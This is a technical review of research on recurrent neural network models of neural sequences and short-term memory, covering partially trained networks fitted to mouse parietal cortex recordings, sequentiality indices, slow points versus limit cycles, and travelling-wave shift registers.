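Rajan and colleagues used two percentages to judge the results. The first measures how much the activity resembles a single bump moving at a steady pace. They aligned all the neurons' responses in time, averaged them, and shifted copies of the average response back to each neuron's original time. The first percentage is the share of the variance across neurons and times that these copies explain. The second is the share of the variance in the recordings that the network's output captures, unit by unit.

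| Activity | Explained by one moving bump | Recordings captured |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons, averaged over trials | 40% | – |
| Untrained network, no input | 5% | 0.15% |
| Untrained network with input | 10% | 0.2% |
| Network with 12% of weights trained | 40% | 85% |

Training 8% of the weights captured only 50% of the variance in the recordings, and training more than 12% brought no further gain.

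The 85% measures how well the network fits the data, and most of that fit comes from the targets. In a check described in the preprint, Rajan and colleagues divided the neurons into two interleaved halves and trained a network on one of them. The network captured about 91% of the variance in that half and 45% in the other. The recorded activity in one half accounts for 49% of the variance in the other, so the network had learned nearly everything the two halves share. The rest of its fit to the trained half came from peculiarities of individual neurons that the targets had supplied.

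The team took the recordings' 40% score as a sign that the PPC does not contain a specialised ring or chain, either of which should produce a much cleaner bump. The score was even lower for trial averages from a single mouse (about 15%) and for single trials (10% to 15%). But unrelated activity lowers the score whatever the mechanism. Even a perfect chain would score 40% if its neurons carried other signals with 1.5 times the variance of the moving bump. Single trials do vary for reasons other than noise. In *History-dependent variability in population dynamics during evidence accumulation in cortex*, Morcos and Harvey (2016) found that each cue or choice affected which groups of PPC neurons were likely to become active next, and that this effect lasted for seconds.

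### What holds the bump and what moves it

To find out how the trained weights work, Rajan and colleagues trained networks of 500 units to produce an idealised sequence. Every unit in it has the same smooth hump of activity, and the humps are evenly spaced in time. Training 8% of the weights was enough to capture 92% of this sequence.

They then numbered the units in firing order. In a ring or a chain, the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ depends mainly on their separation, $i - j$. All the pairs with a given separation lie along one diagonal of the weight matrix, so the team averaged the weights along each diagonal and split every weight into two parts:

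$$W_{ij} = m(i-j) + \delta_{ij} .$$

Here $m$ is the average for that separation and $\delta_{ij}$ is the remainder. They also rebuilt the network from each part alone and ran it with the original inputs.

With all the weights trained, the average profile $m$ was asymmetric, and a network rebuilt from it produced a moving bump much like that of a ring with shifted weights. With 8% trained, $m$ looked symmetric. Units close together in the sequence excited each other and more distant ones inhibited each other, as in a ring that holds a bump still, and the bump in the rebuilt network did not move. The leftover weights could not produce the sequence by themselves either.

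The rebuilt networks are stronger evidence than the profile's appearance. In the ring model, shifting the weights by a small distance $s$ moves a bump at a speed of about $s/\tau$. This sequence passes through 500 units in 10.5 seconds, or one unit every 21 ms, and $\tau$ is 10 ms, so a shift of about half a position would be enough to move the bump at this speed. A shift that small would be impossible to see in a noisy average. But the bump stopped when only the averages were left, so something other than such a shift must have been moving it.

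To find what moves the bump, Rajan and colleagues added the input from the leftover weights to the external input, aligned the sum to each unit's active time and averaged it over units. The result was asymmetric in time, and they identified this asymmetry as the cause of the movement. On this account, the network needs both the irregular leftover weights and a constantly changing external input to move the bump along, while the average weights keep it compact.

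The asymmetric sum is weaker evidence than it seems. The network's equation requires a unit's total input to equal $x + \tau\, dx/dt$, which is very nearly the unit's own activation 10 ms later. The input must therefore run slightly ahead of the activity in any moving sequence, whatever drives it. If the average weights contribute a symmetric part, all the asymmetry must come from the two remaining sources. Adding those sources together also hides how much each contributes. Running the trained network with a constant or unfamiliar input would separate their contributions.

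The "irregular" leftover weights still contain nonrandom structure. With 8% of the weights trained, 40 units send strong retrained connections to the whole network, while the other 460 send only their original weak ones. Averaging over separation treats all 500 senders alike, so the leftover weights include this difference between them.

### How random is the trained network?

The network is still mostly random by count, because 92% of its weights never changed, but those weights account for only about 0.2% of the total squared strength. Training raised the variance of the weights from 0.005 to 2.2, so the retrained weights must be about 75 times as large as the untouched ones (comparing root mean squares). The changes were similarly large when the network was fitted to the actual recordings, where training changed each adjustable weight by nearly 60 times the average size of a weight in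 the starting network.

Rajan and colleagues note that cortex also has a few strong synapses among many weak ones. They put the ratio of the largest weight to a typical one at about 20, within the range that experiments support. The comparison is reasonable for the overall shape of the weight distribution. But the network shows only that a small set of very strong, carefully fitted connections can drive a sequence through a weak random background, not that random wiring nearly produces sequences by itself.

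Activity in the network fitted to the recordings is higher-dimensional than a ring's. Accounting for 95% of the variance takes 14 principal components in the fitted network, 38 in the untrained network and 24 in the recordings. In a hand-built ring with cosine weights, about two components account for most of the variance.

Small errors in the fitted weights also disrupt the sequence. When Rajan and colleagues added random errors to all the weights of the 8% network, its match to the idealised sequence fell below 50% once the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.027, roughly half a percent of the size of a typical retrained weight. Training with noise raised this limit by only a third. Moving bumps therefore don't always withstand random weight errors, although the hand-built one of Si, Romani and Tsodyks did. In the 8% network, the strong positive and negative weights probably have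 to cancel almost exactly, so small errors upset the balance.

Such precision would be hard for a brain to maintain. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, a 2020 review, reports that the PPC's coding of the remembered turn is mostly stable within a day but reorganises over weeks, and individual neurons change roles. Rajan and colleagues suggest that continuing plasticity might correct errors as they arise.

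### Holding one of several memories

A single sequence can track time but cannot store a choice, so for the full maze task the team trained a network of 569 units to produce two. Of these units, 211 were trained to match left-preferring neurons, 226 to match right-preferring neurons, and 132 to match neurons that fire on both kinds of trial. The inputs differed between left and right trials for the first 4 seconds, were identical during a 3-second delay, and then differed again. During the delay, only the active sequence distinguished left trials from right trials. With 16% of its weights trained, the network again captured 85% of the recordings.

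To compare this with a more familiar kind of memory, the team gave another network constant targets, so that it stored each choice as a fixed point with persistent activity. Each network's score was the difference between its units' activity on preferred and opposite trials, divided by the sum of the two. A score of 1 means the units for one choice are silent when the mouse chooses the other, and 0 means the memory is gone.

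| Targets | Weights trained | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised sequences | 10% | 0.91 |
| Sequences from the recordings | 16% | 0.85 |
| Constant activity | 23% | 0.81 |

The fixed-point network scored 0 when only 16% of its weights were trained. The weights changed by a similar total amount for idealised sequences and fixed points, and Rajan and colleagues concluded that sequences are a workable alternative, without claiming a large advantage. The selectivity score for the network fitted to the recordings needs some caution, because the team measured selectivity at 10 seconds. For that network, this falls in the turn period, when the left and right inputs differ again and could help to keep the two sequences apart.

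Sequences can store more than two alternatives. A network of 500 units with 25% of its weights trained produced five separate 8-second sequences and kept the right one going through a 4-second delay. About 3% of the units were active at a time. When the team shortened each unit's active period until only 1.6% were active at a time, the units still fired in sequence, but the network no longer stored which cue it had received. Adding a group of units, making up 4% of the network, that fired in the same order on all five kinds of trial restored the memory. The team proposes that neurons without a preferred turn play the same role in the PPC, supplying current to sequences too sparse to sustain themselves.

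The number of sequences a network could hold grew in proportion to the number of units with trainable outputs and fell as more units were active at once. Doubling the network to 1,000 units at the same settings should therefore allow about ten sequences. Storing more sequences made the network less tolerant of noise.

The model's noise level can also be roughly compared with mouse behaviour. Mice make errors on 15% to 20% of trials. Since a mouse that has forgotten the cue still guesses correctly half the time, this implies that it forgets on 30% to 40% of trials. The model forgot this often at a noise amplitude of 0.4 to 0.5, but its performance drops steeply in that range, so a mouse with slightly more noise would be guessing on nearly every trial.

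All of these networks produced sequences because their targets were sequences. The fixed-point network was trained by the same procedure but with constant targets, and it produced persistent activity instead. Partial in-network training can show which wiring is sufficient for a given pattern of activity, but not whether that pattern would arise in a network trained only to turn the right way at the junction, with no targets for its individual units.

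### How much of the sequence comes from outside

The model's explanation of how activity moves through the sequence depends on invented inputs. Harvey and colleagues had reasons to think that the PPC does more than follow what the mouse sees and does. Differences in running during the delay did not explain the choice-specific activity. Only 1.3% of neurons had significant activity at particular places when mice passively watched films of runs through the maze, compared with 32.3% when they did the task.

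*Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex* (Krumin, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reached a different conclusion from a similar virtual maze in which mice made visual decisions. A mouse's position and heading angle together closely predicted both the activity of single neurons and their arrangement into left and right sequences. Adding the mouse's decision improved the prediction only slightly. A mouse about to turn left may already be facing slightly left.

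If the same is true of the memory task, then left and right inputs differ during the delay, whereas the model assumes they are identical, and the PPC would need less internal memory to keep the sequences apart. Muscimol impairs performance, which shows that the PPC is necessary for the task but is compatible with either account. Other areas have similar sequences. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes activity spanning the whole trial in the primary visual and retrosplenial cortex as well as the PPC during a navigation task, so at least some of the ordering could reach the PPC from elsewhere.

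### Later networks with tighter constraints

Later work relaxed some of the model's assumptions. Hardy and Buonomano (2018) extended the approach to networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, whereas a single unit in the 2016 network can excite some units and inhibit others. The 2016 method also restricts which weights may change but gives every recorded neuron a target. Kim, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *Distributing task-related neural activity across a cortical network through task-independent connections*, fitted only a subset of the neurons in a spiking network to recordings from motor cortex. Realistic activity also appeared in the untrained neurons, showing that strong existing connections can spread the learned activity.

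A model that fits the data well may still have the wrong mechanism. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, raise this problem for data-fitted models in general, and their presentation lists the 2016 network as an example of the approach. They simulated a "teacher" network, whose mechanism they knew, and fitted a "student" network to the activity of some of its neurons. They found that the two could work differently even when the activity of their single units matched. The PPC targets came from a few hundred neurons, pooled over six mice and recorded about 65 at a time, so this is a real concern for the 2016 network.

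In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar fixed a network's connections and fitted it to a small number of recorded neurons. It predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but the predictions failed without the wiring. The number of neurons they had to record depended on how many dimensions the activity occupied, not on the size of the network. A partial recording of a circuit like the PPC is therefore much more useful if someone has also mapped the connections.

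Kuan, Bondanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic wiring motifs in posterior parietal cortex support decision-making*, began such a map by imaging PPC neurons in a virtual maze and then examining them with electron microscopy. They found that excitatory neurons preferentially contact inhibitory neurons that prefer the same turn, and that these inhibitory neurons contact excitatory neurons that prefer the opposite turn. Activity for a left turn should therefore suppress the neurons for a right turn, which the 569-unit network also had to do to keep its sequences separate. Choice-related connections in the PPC are thus not random, but this pattern does not explain why neurons with the same preference fire in a particular order.

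Rajan and colleagues also argued that an area with so many functions is unlikely to have wiring specialised for sequences. But *Task specificity in mouse parietal cortex* (Lee, Krumin and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings of the same neurons in two tasks. Neurons active in a virtual T-maze were typically inactive when the mouse made its choices with a steering wheel, and vice versa. If different tasks use largely different neurons, the circuit for one task could be more specialised than Rajan and colleagues suggested.

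The effect of a connection may also change during a trial. Ioffe, Thiberge and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making*, stimulated single neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and measured the response of others. The influence of one neuron on another differed from its influence outside the task, mainly while the mouse was seeing cues and deciding. They propose that the brain rapidly modulates its connectivity. An RNN with fixed weights could show a similar change, because the effect of a small perturbation depends on both the weight and the slope of the receiving unit's activation function, and that slope changes with the unit's activity. Repeating the stimulation experiment in a network fitted to the same recordings would show how much of the change fixed weights can explain.

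## Short-term memory tasks: when training yields sequences and what drives them

The networks that Rajan, Harvey and Tank built in 2016 produced sequences because every unit had a target that placed it in one. Testing whether sequences also arise without such targets requires setting targets only for the output and leaving the other units free. Orhan and Ma (2019) did this on a large scale in *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*. They trained RNNs of threshold-linear (ReLU) units on five main tasks with a one-second delay. Some tasks required the network to report a stimulus after the delay, and others to compare it with a second one.

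Orhan and Ma trained networks with 800 settings of the hyperparameters, the choices an experimenter makes before training, such as the initial strength of the connections between units. Some trained networks stored the stimulus as nearly persistent activity and others as a clear neural sequence, but many fell in between.

### A score for sequences

To place each network on this spectrum, Orhan and Ma defined a sequentiality index with two terms:

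$$\text{SI} = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{r_i^{\text{in}}}{r_i^{\text{out}}} .$$

The first term is the entropy of the peak times, computed from the fraction $p_b$ of units whose activity peaks in each time bin $b$. The entropy is zero if all units peak in the same bin and greatest if their peaks are spread evenly. The second term measures how brief each unit's activity is by comparing its average rate in a short window around its peak, $r_i^{\text{in}}$, with its average rate during the rest of the trial, $r_i^{\text{out}}$.

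Suppose a network has 100 units and the trial has 20 bins. In a clean sequence, five units peak in each bin, which gives an entropy of $\ln 20 = 3.0$. If each unit fires ten times as fast near its peak as elsewhere, the second term is $\ln 10 = 2.3$. The table compares this sequence with two other patterns.

| Activity of the 100 units | Spread of peaks | Brevity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sequence | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
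| Steady firing, with peaks 10% above the rest caused by noise | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| One brief burst by all units together | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Steady firing scores 3.0 because noise scatters the peaks almost evenly over the trial, so although the index is useful for comparing networks, it has no natural threshold above which a network counts as having a sequence. It also measures only the pattern of activity, so a chain, a moving bump and a network driven by a changing input could all get the same score.

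### What raised and lowered the score

The task was the most informative factor, but it explained only 20% of the variance in the index across networks ($R^2 = 0.20$). The next most informative factor explained 8%. Two networks trained on the same task could therefore still differ a great deal in the index.

Networks showed more sequential activity when trained on temporally complex tasks, in which they have to do different things at different times in the trial. Such tasks already require the network's state to change over time, while a task that only involves reporting a remembered stimulus requires less change during the delay.

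Making the length of the delay vary from trial to trial lowered the index. The reason lies in the readout. If the delay always lasts $T$, the readout weights $C_i$ have to satisfy

$$\sum_i C_i\, r_i(T) = y$$

at that one moment for each remembered value $y$. What the units do earlier in the delay hardly matters. If the delay can end at any time, the same weights must give the right answer at every possible $T$. Persistent activity meets all these conditions at once because $r_i$ doesn't change. A sequence can meet them too, but only if the readout gives suitable weights to every unit along the way, including those that fire for other remembered values. Variable delays therefore make sequences less likely without ruling them out.

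Strong coupling between the units before training raised the index. Random matrix theory suggests why. If each unit starts with a connection only to itself, every eigenvalue of the weight matrix is real, and each unit's activity grows or fades without rotating into another's. Random connections between units spread the eigenvalues over a disc in the complex plane, which widens as the connections get larger. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate as it decays. In the simplest case, one unit follows $e^{-at}\cos\omega t$ and another $e^{-at}\sin\omega t$, so the second peaks after the first. A strongly coupled network contains many such rotations at different speeds, so its units peak at different times even before training. Training then only has to make this pattern last long enough and fit a readout to it.

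Networks that had already learned another task also became more sequential than networks trained from scratch. One plausible reason is that the first task leaves strong, structured connections between units, which would make the network similar to one with strong initial coupling. This effect complicates comparisons with animals, because they have always learned other things before an experiment begins.

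Orhan and Ma found that the index also rose when they gave some networks signals about a simulated animal's location, which were irrelevant to the memory task. As the animal moves, these signals drive different units in turn, so part of the firing order comes from the input. Recordings by Krumin, Lee and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of parietal sequences in mice running through a maze.

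Symmetric Hebbian plasticity had the opposite effect. It strengthens the connections between units that are active together, by the same amount in both directions, while the trial is running. If $r$ is the list of current firing rates, the weights change by $\gamma\, r r^{\mathsf T}$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The extra input that this produces is

$$\gamma\, r r^{\mathsf T} r = \gamma |r|^2\, r ,$$

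which is the current pattern again, multiplied by a positive number. Whatever pattern the stimulus sets up thus reinforces itself, and activity tends to stay where it is instead of moving on to other units.

### Weights in order of peak time

To see what moves the activity along, Orhan and Ma sorted the units by peak time and averaged the recurrent weights by how far apart units were in that order, as Rajan and colleagues had. In the more sequential networks, a unit on average excited those that peaked a little after it more than those that peaked a little before. In networks with nearly persistent activity, the averaged weights were closer to symmetric.

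The same kind of asymmetry moves a bump around a ring with shifted weights. It also appeared in the 2016 network when training could change all the weights.

However, sorting units by peak time produces some asymmetry in the weights even in a random network. If unit A happens to excite unit B strongly, B will tend to peak after A, so the weight is counted as a forward one. Comparing the size of the asymmetry with that in an untrained network sorted the same way is more informative than showing that asymmetry exists.

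The average weights also can't show whether a sequence would stop at its last unit or start again if the trial continued, and neither can the trial itself.

### One sequence, two mechanisms

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, found both outcomes in networks trained on the same task. They began with a very simple task called delayed activation. The network starts in a particular state, receives no input, keeps its output at 0 during the delay, and then switches it to 1 for a short response period.

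Their first networks had 100 units with a time constant of 10 ms and a restricted weight matrix,

$$W = m^{(1)} n^{(1)\mathsf T} + m^{(2)} n^{(2)\mathsf T} ,$$

in which each $m$ and $n$ is a list of 100 numbers that training can change. A matrix of this form has rank 2, and its recurrent input depends on the firing rates only through two weighted sums, $\kappa_1 = n^{(1)\mathsf T} r$ and $\kappa_2 = n^{(2)\mathsf T} r$. The behaviour of 100 units then reduces to the movement of one point in a plane, which the experimenters could draw.

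They set the delay to 75 ms and the response period to 10 ms, and varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a learning rate of 1, the network failed. At 0.01, it learned a limit cycle with a period much longer than the trial. At 0.0001, it learned a set of slow points, and its state moved slowly through them during the delay before reaching the region where the output switches on.

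When sorted by peak time, the units of both successful networks fired in sequence during the trial. These sequences are much less sparse than those in HVC, because every unit's activity depends on the same two numbers. Suppose the state goes halfway round a circle during the trial and the size of each unit's activity follows a cosine of the angle. With 20 bins, activity near the peak is then only about 1.6 times activity elsewhere, and the sequentiality index is 3.5. This index is closer to the score for steady firing with noise than to the score for the clean sequence.

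A network can also change its mechanism during training. One network, trained with a delay of 150 ms and a learning rate of 0.01, had formed a line of slow points by epoch 40,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training trials). The line had bent by epoch 67,000 and had become a limit cycle by epoch 130,000. The mechanism an experimenter finds may therefore depend on when training stopped.

### Two equations for a delay

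Kurtkaya and colleagues explained these results with two models, each with a single trainable parameter $r$. In both, time is measured in units of the time constant.

The slow-point model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 + r, \qquad x(0) = 0 .$$

If $r$ is negative, there are two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. They merge at $r = 0$ and disappear when $r$ is positive, but for small positive $r$ the state still moves very slowly near $x = 0$, where the fixed points used to be. Dynamicists call this a ghost. The output switches on when $x$ becomes very large, which happens at

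$$t^* = \int_0^\infty \frac{dx}{x^2 + r} = \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt r} .$$

A delay of 20 time constants, or 200 ms in these networks, requires $r = 0.0062$.

In the limit-cycle model, the state goes round a circle $r$ times per unit of time, and the output is on whenever

$$x(t) = \sin(2\pi r t)$$

is negative. It first switches on after half a turn, at $t^* = 1/(2r)$. The same delay of 20 time constants requires $r = 0.025$.

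Both models can produce any delay, but they differ in how easily training can find the right $r$. The error is zero at the best value $r^*$ and rises on both sides from a sharp point, so the gradient doesn't fade as $r$ approaches $r^*$. If $r$ is just above $r^*$, the next step lowers it by the learning rate times the slope. If that step is too large, $r$ drops so low that the output would switch on only after the trial had ended. The output is then 0 throughout the trial and a small change in $r$ doesn't affect the error, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

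The highest safe learning rate is therefore the distance from $r^*$ to the edge of this flat region, divided by the slope just above $r^*$. When the delay is much longer than the response period, the calculation gives

$$\alpha_{\text{slow}} \approx \frac{\pi^2 T_r}{2T_d^3} \Big/ \frac{2T_d^2}{\pi^2} = \frac{\pi^4 T_r}{4\,T_d^{5}} , \qquad
\alpha_{\text{cycle}} \approx \frac{T_r}{2T_d^2} \Big/ 2T_d = \frac{T_r}{4\,T_d^{3}} .$$

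The safe learning rate falls as the fifth power of the delay for the slow point but only as the third power for the cycle, so doubling the delay lowers it 32-fold and 8-fold, respectively. If the response period is as long as the delay, the exponents are 4 and 2 instead.

The difference comes from the way each delay depends on $r$. To double its delay, the cycle has to halve $r$, while the slow point has to cut $r$ to a quarter, because its delay varies as $1/\sqrt r$. For long delays, the right value for a slow point is thus squeezed against zero, and a small error in $r$ has a large effect. Without the approximation, a response period of 50 ms and a time constant of 10 ms give these limits:

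| Delay | Highest learning rate, slow point | Highest learning rate, cycle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.00068 | 0.00083 | 1.2 |
| 200 ms | 0.000027 | 0.00013 | 4.6 |
| 400 ms | 0.0000010 | 0.000017 | 17 |

Rescaling $r$ in either model would change the values, so only the trend matters. At each delay, some learning rates are too high for training to find a slow point but low enough for it to find a cycle, and the range of such rates widens as the delay grows. Either a longer delay or a higher learning rate can therefore make a network learn cycles instead of slow points.

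Once the state of the slow-point model has escaped, nothing brings it back, so the output stays on. This is fine if the trial ends with the response. If the output has to return to 0 for a period of silence, the network needs some way to leave the response region, and a cycle does this by itself. Suppose the delay is 200 ms, the response period 50 ms and the silence 50 ms. A cycle with a period of 300 ms works if the output is on only when $x$ is below $-0.87$, which is true from 200 to 250 ms.

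The same example suggests that a long silence might not favour cycles. Requiring more than 250 ms of silence would penalise this cycle because its output would switch on again at 500 ms. A network would then have to come to rest after responding.

### The results from 80,000 networks

To test these predictions, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained about 80,000 RNNs. Most had 100 units and unrestricted weights, and were trained on a memory task called delayed cue discrimination. In this task, one of two input channels is active for 30 ms. After a delay of up to 400 ms, the network must activate the matching output channel for 50 ms. In one version the trial ends there, and in the other the outputs must return to 0 for a further 50 ms.

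Without the silence, both mechanisms appeared. Slow points were common at short delays and low learning rates, and cycles replaced them as the delay grew. At still longer delays or higher learning rates, training failed. With the silence, all the successful networks learned cycles. In a separate set of 1,600 rank-2 networks trained on delayed activation, adding a silence of only 30 ms also made cycles much more common.

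For each learning rate, the experimenters estimated the delay at which learning failed. They then fitted a power law in which the highest workable learning rate is proportional to $T_d^{-\beta}$.

| Limit | Predicted $\beta$ | Fitted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any learning, no silence after the response | 2 to 3 | 2.72 ± 0.07 |
| Any learning, 50 ms of silence | 2 to 3 | 2.65 ± 0.23 |
| Slow points, no silence | 4 to 5 | 4.05 ± 0.10 |

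Doubling the delay thus cuts the highest workable learning rate by a factor of about 6.6, and the highest rate at which networks still learn slow points by a factor of about 17. The agreement is surprisingly good for models with one trainable parameter, though the predicted ranges are wide. The law for slow points holds only at high learning rates. At delays above 100 ms, slow points became rarer than it predicts, presumably because cycles had replaced them.

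Kurtkaya and colleagues' first preprint, from February 2025, used just over 35,000 networks and gave different exponents, about −2.40 without the silence and −1.57 with it. This suggested that the silence made long delays considerably easier to learn, since doubling the delay would lower the workable learning rate about threefold with the silence and fivefold without it. The published version added networks and estimated the breakdown delays by fitting a saturating curve to the failure rates, instead of a straight line above a threshold. With these changes, the two exponents became indistinguishable. The silence changes which mechanism a network learns, but there is no longer good evidence that it changes how learning scales with the delay.

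Two control experiments support the idea that the delay itself causes the difficulty. Networks with a time constant of 20 ms followed the same scaling. When the task had no delay and the response length varied instead, the exponent fell to 0.38, so doubling the response length required a learning rate only 1.3 times lower.

This all applies to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, where the step is proportional to the gradient. Many experimenters instead use Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Since the argument depends on steep gradients causing long steps, the exponents could well differ with Adam.

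### After the trial ends

During a trial, a slow-point network and a limit-cycle network can produce the same output and similar sequences of activity. To tell them apart, the experimenters ran each network without input for nine more trial lengths. The slow-point networks settled into a constant pattern of activity. The limit-cycle networks kept repeating their sequence, and often the response too. In the one-number model of the cycle, with a delay of 200 ms, the output is on from 200 to 400 ms, off until 600 ms, and then on again.

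They had tens of thousands of networks to classify, so they needed an automatic test. They reduced each network's extended activity to its first two principal components, correlated the network's states at different times, and calculated the fraction of the power in these correlations that was at low frequencies. If the fraction was at least half, they classified the network as using slow points, and otherwise as using a limit cycle. Across the trained networks, the fractions fell into two well-separated groups.

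The test has no simple equivalent in animals, because an animal gets a reward or a new cue after each trial. Kurtkaya and colleagues also point out that the effective connections in its brain can change within a single trial. A recording that stops when the animal responds would fit either mechanism. Occasional trials with an unexpectedly long delay and no signal to respond would be more informative, since a cycle should repeat the early part of the sequence. The distinction also affects whether the activity can serve as a clock, because once a sequence repeats, the same activity occurs at more than one time.

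### Earlier memory networks with slow manifolds and oscillations

Slow manifolds and limit cycles had both turned up in memory networks some years earlier. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to store one stimulus, wait, and then respond according to that stimulus and a second one. They stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on by itself, much as the later study did, and sorted the networks into four groups:

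- In 703 networks, activity stayed where it was, at a fixed point that stored the memory.
- In 534, activity moved on and ended at a fixed point that was the same whatever the stimulus had been.
- In 182, it ended in a limit cycle.
- In the remaining 105, it ended in one or the other, depending on the stimulus.

The second group is closest to the slow-point networks of 2025. Its units were active at different times during the delay. Near the final fixed point, many eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, so activity decayed very slowly in some directions. The state moved along a slow manifold towards the fixed point, and the memory lasted until the state arrived. When Ghazizadeh and Ching lengthened the delay, these networks worked at up to twice the usual length, beyond which the memory was gradually lost. The networks that stored memories at fixed points still worked at five times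 the usual delay.

Noise reversed the ranking. When the experimenters added noise to the first stimulus, the networks with memory fixed points broke down after a modest amount, while those with slow manifolds or limit cycles tolerated noise as strong as the stimulus itself. The explanation is that noise builds up while the stimulus is on and can push the state towards the wrong fixed point, which then preserves the mistake. (The noise came with the stimulus, so the result says little about noise during the delay.)

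The training procedure may have encouraged slow manifolds because it rewarded networks for keeping one weighted combination of their activity constant during the delay, even as individual units changed. As in Orhan and Ma's experiments, properties of the untrained network also influenced what it learned. Networks whose feedback weights varied widely at the start tended to store memories at fixed points, and those with less varied weights developed slow manifolds or cycles, so the exact proportions of the four groups depend on the range of starting conditions.

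In the slow-manifold networks, units with neighbouring peak times were more strongly connected than other pairs, a pattern Ghazizadeh and Ching compare to a daisy chain. Because the measure combines the weights in both directions, it can't explain why the activity moves forwards. Orhan and Ma address that question more directly by comparing forward and backward weights.

Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found a mechanism that complicates the later division into slow points and cycles. Their 256-unit networks compared the frequencies of two noisy waves separated by a delay of 25 to 35 time constants. The activity oscillated during the delay, and by the end of the delay its amplitude encoded the first wave's frequency, with higher frequencies giving smaller amplitudes. The wave's phase, which was irrelevant to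 the task, affected only the state's position on its circular path.

When the experimenters prolonged the delay, the oscillation slowly grew until it reached a limit cycle, and by then the memory was gone. The equation for a limit cycle with a slow rate $\varepsilon$ shows how this happens:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \varepsilon\, r(1-r) .$$

Two memories stored as amplitudes of 0.2 and 0.4 grow to 0.40 and 0.64 after a time $1/\varepsilon$, and a readout can still separate them easily. After $5/\varepsilon$ they reach 0.97 and 0.99, and a little noise would hide the difference. In the trained networks, convergence took about a dozen times as long as the interval from the start of the trial to the end of the delay, so the memory lasted well beyond the task.

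The memory in these networks depends on slow movement across a manifold, even though the activity oscillates and ends in a limit cycle. A test based only on what happens long after the trial would group them with the limit-cycle networks of 2025, in which the cycle itself produces the delay. To find out where a network's memory is stored, an experimenter also has to measure how long the activity paths that follow different stimuli stay apart.

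Slow points can appear suddenly during training, and the training curve can hide this large change in mechanism. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained networks of 40 units to add two numbers presented at different times. To find slow points, they minimised the network's squared speed, $|dx/dt|^2$, starting from states it had visited. In one network, accuracy hardly improved for 120 epochs. The slow points then rearranged within a few epochs, and accuracy rose sharply straight afterwards. In another, a first rearrangement around epoch 800 caused only a brief spike in the error and no improvement, and the rearrangement that improved performance came around epoch 2,500.

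Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained rank-1 networks, whose behaviour can be described by a known equation in one variable. These networks learned the task by forming a region between 0 and 2, the range of possible sums, where the variable drifted very slowly. The region did not need to contain true fixed points because the drift was slow enough not to matter within a trial, as with the remembered angles in Ságodi and colleagues' networks.

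## Remembering a list: items carried along by travelling waves

To repeat a list, a network has to store each item and its place in the order. Adding up the items' activity patterns loses the order, because A + B + C equals C + B + A. Giving each item its own stationary bump fails when an item occurs twice, because both occurrences activate the same units.

### The shift register

A shift register solves the problem with a row of storage places whose contents all move one place along at every step. Suppose a register has three places and new items enter at place 3. As A, B and C arrive, the contents of places 1 to 3 go from (–, –, A) to (–, A, B) to (A, B, C). Each item moves on before the next one arrives, so no item overwrites another, even when the list repeats an item, as in A, A, C.

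To repeat the list, the register needs a connection from place 1 back to place 3 and a readout that looks only at place 3. The next three states are (B, C, A), (C, A, B) and (A, B, C), so the readout gives A, B, C and then starts again. With $s$ places, and $z_i$ for the contents of place $i$, the rule is

$$z_i(t+1) = z_{i+1}(t) \;\text{ for } i < s, \qquad z_s(t+1) = z_1(t) .$$

If each item is a list of $d$ numbers, the register needs $s \times d$ dimensions. Time advances in whole steps here, so a memory that neither fades nor grows has eigenvalues of size 1. Everything returns to its starting place after $s$ steps, so every eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^s = 1$. For three places, the eigenvalues lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on the unit circle. Activity that moves along a row like this without changing shape is a travelling wave.

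### Waves hidden in trained weights

Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2024), in *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for shift registers in plain RNNs with 64 or 128 tanh units. In the repeat copy task, a network received eight vectors of eight entries (+1 or −1), one vector per step. It then had to reproduce the list over and over for up to 100 steps without further input. In three other tasks, each new output was a fixed linear combination of stored values. Training did not constrain the weights and set targets only for the output.

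The activity of the individual units showed no recognisable structure. The waves appeared only after a change of basis, which describes the state as a mixture of certain activity patterns instead of listing each unit's activity. Karuvally and colleagues started with the patterns that the readout detects, which correspond to the entry place. Multiplying these by the recurrent weights shows where the contents go next, so repeating the multiplication gives the patterns for the other places. In the new coordinates, items moved from place 8 down to place 1. The weight matrix, rewritten in these coordinates, copied each place to the next and place 1 back to place 8.

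They also compared the eigenvalues of each trained network, linearised around a fixed point, with those of the theoretical register. On the repeat copy task, the eigenvalue angles in the 128-unit networks trained without a penalty on large weights differed from the theoretical angles by an average of 0.0005 radians, or about 0.03 degrees. Neighbouring groups of eigenvalues are 45 degrees apart.

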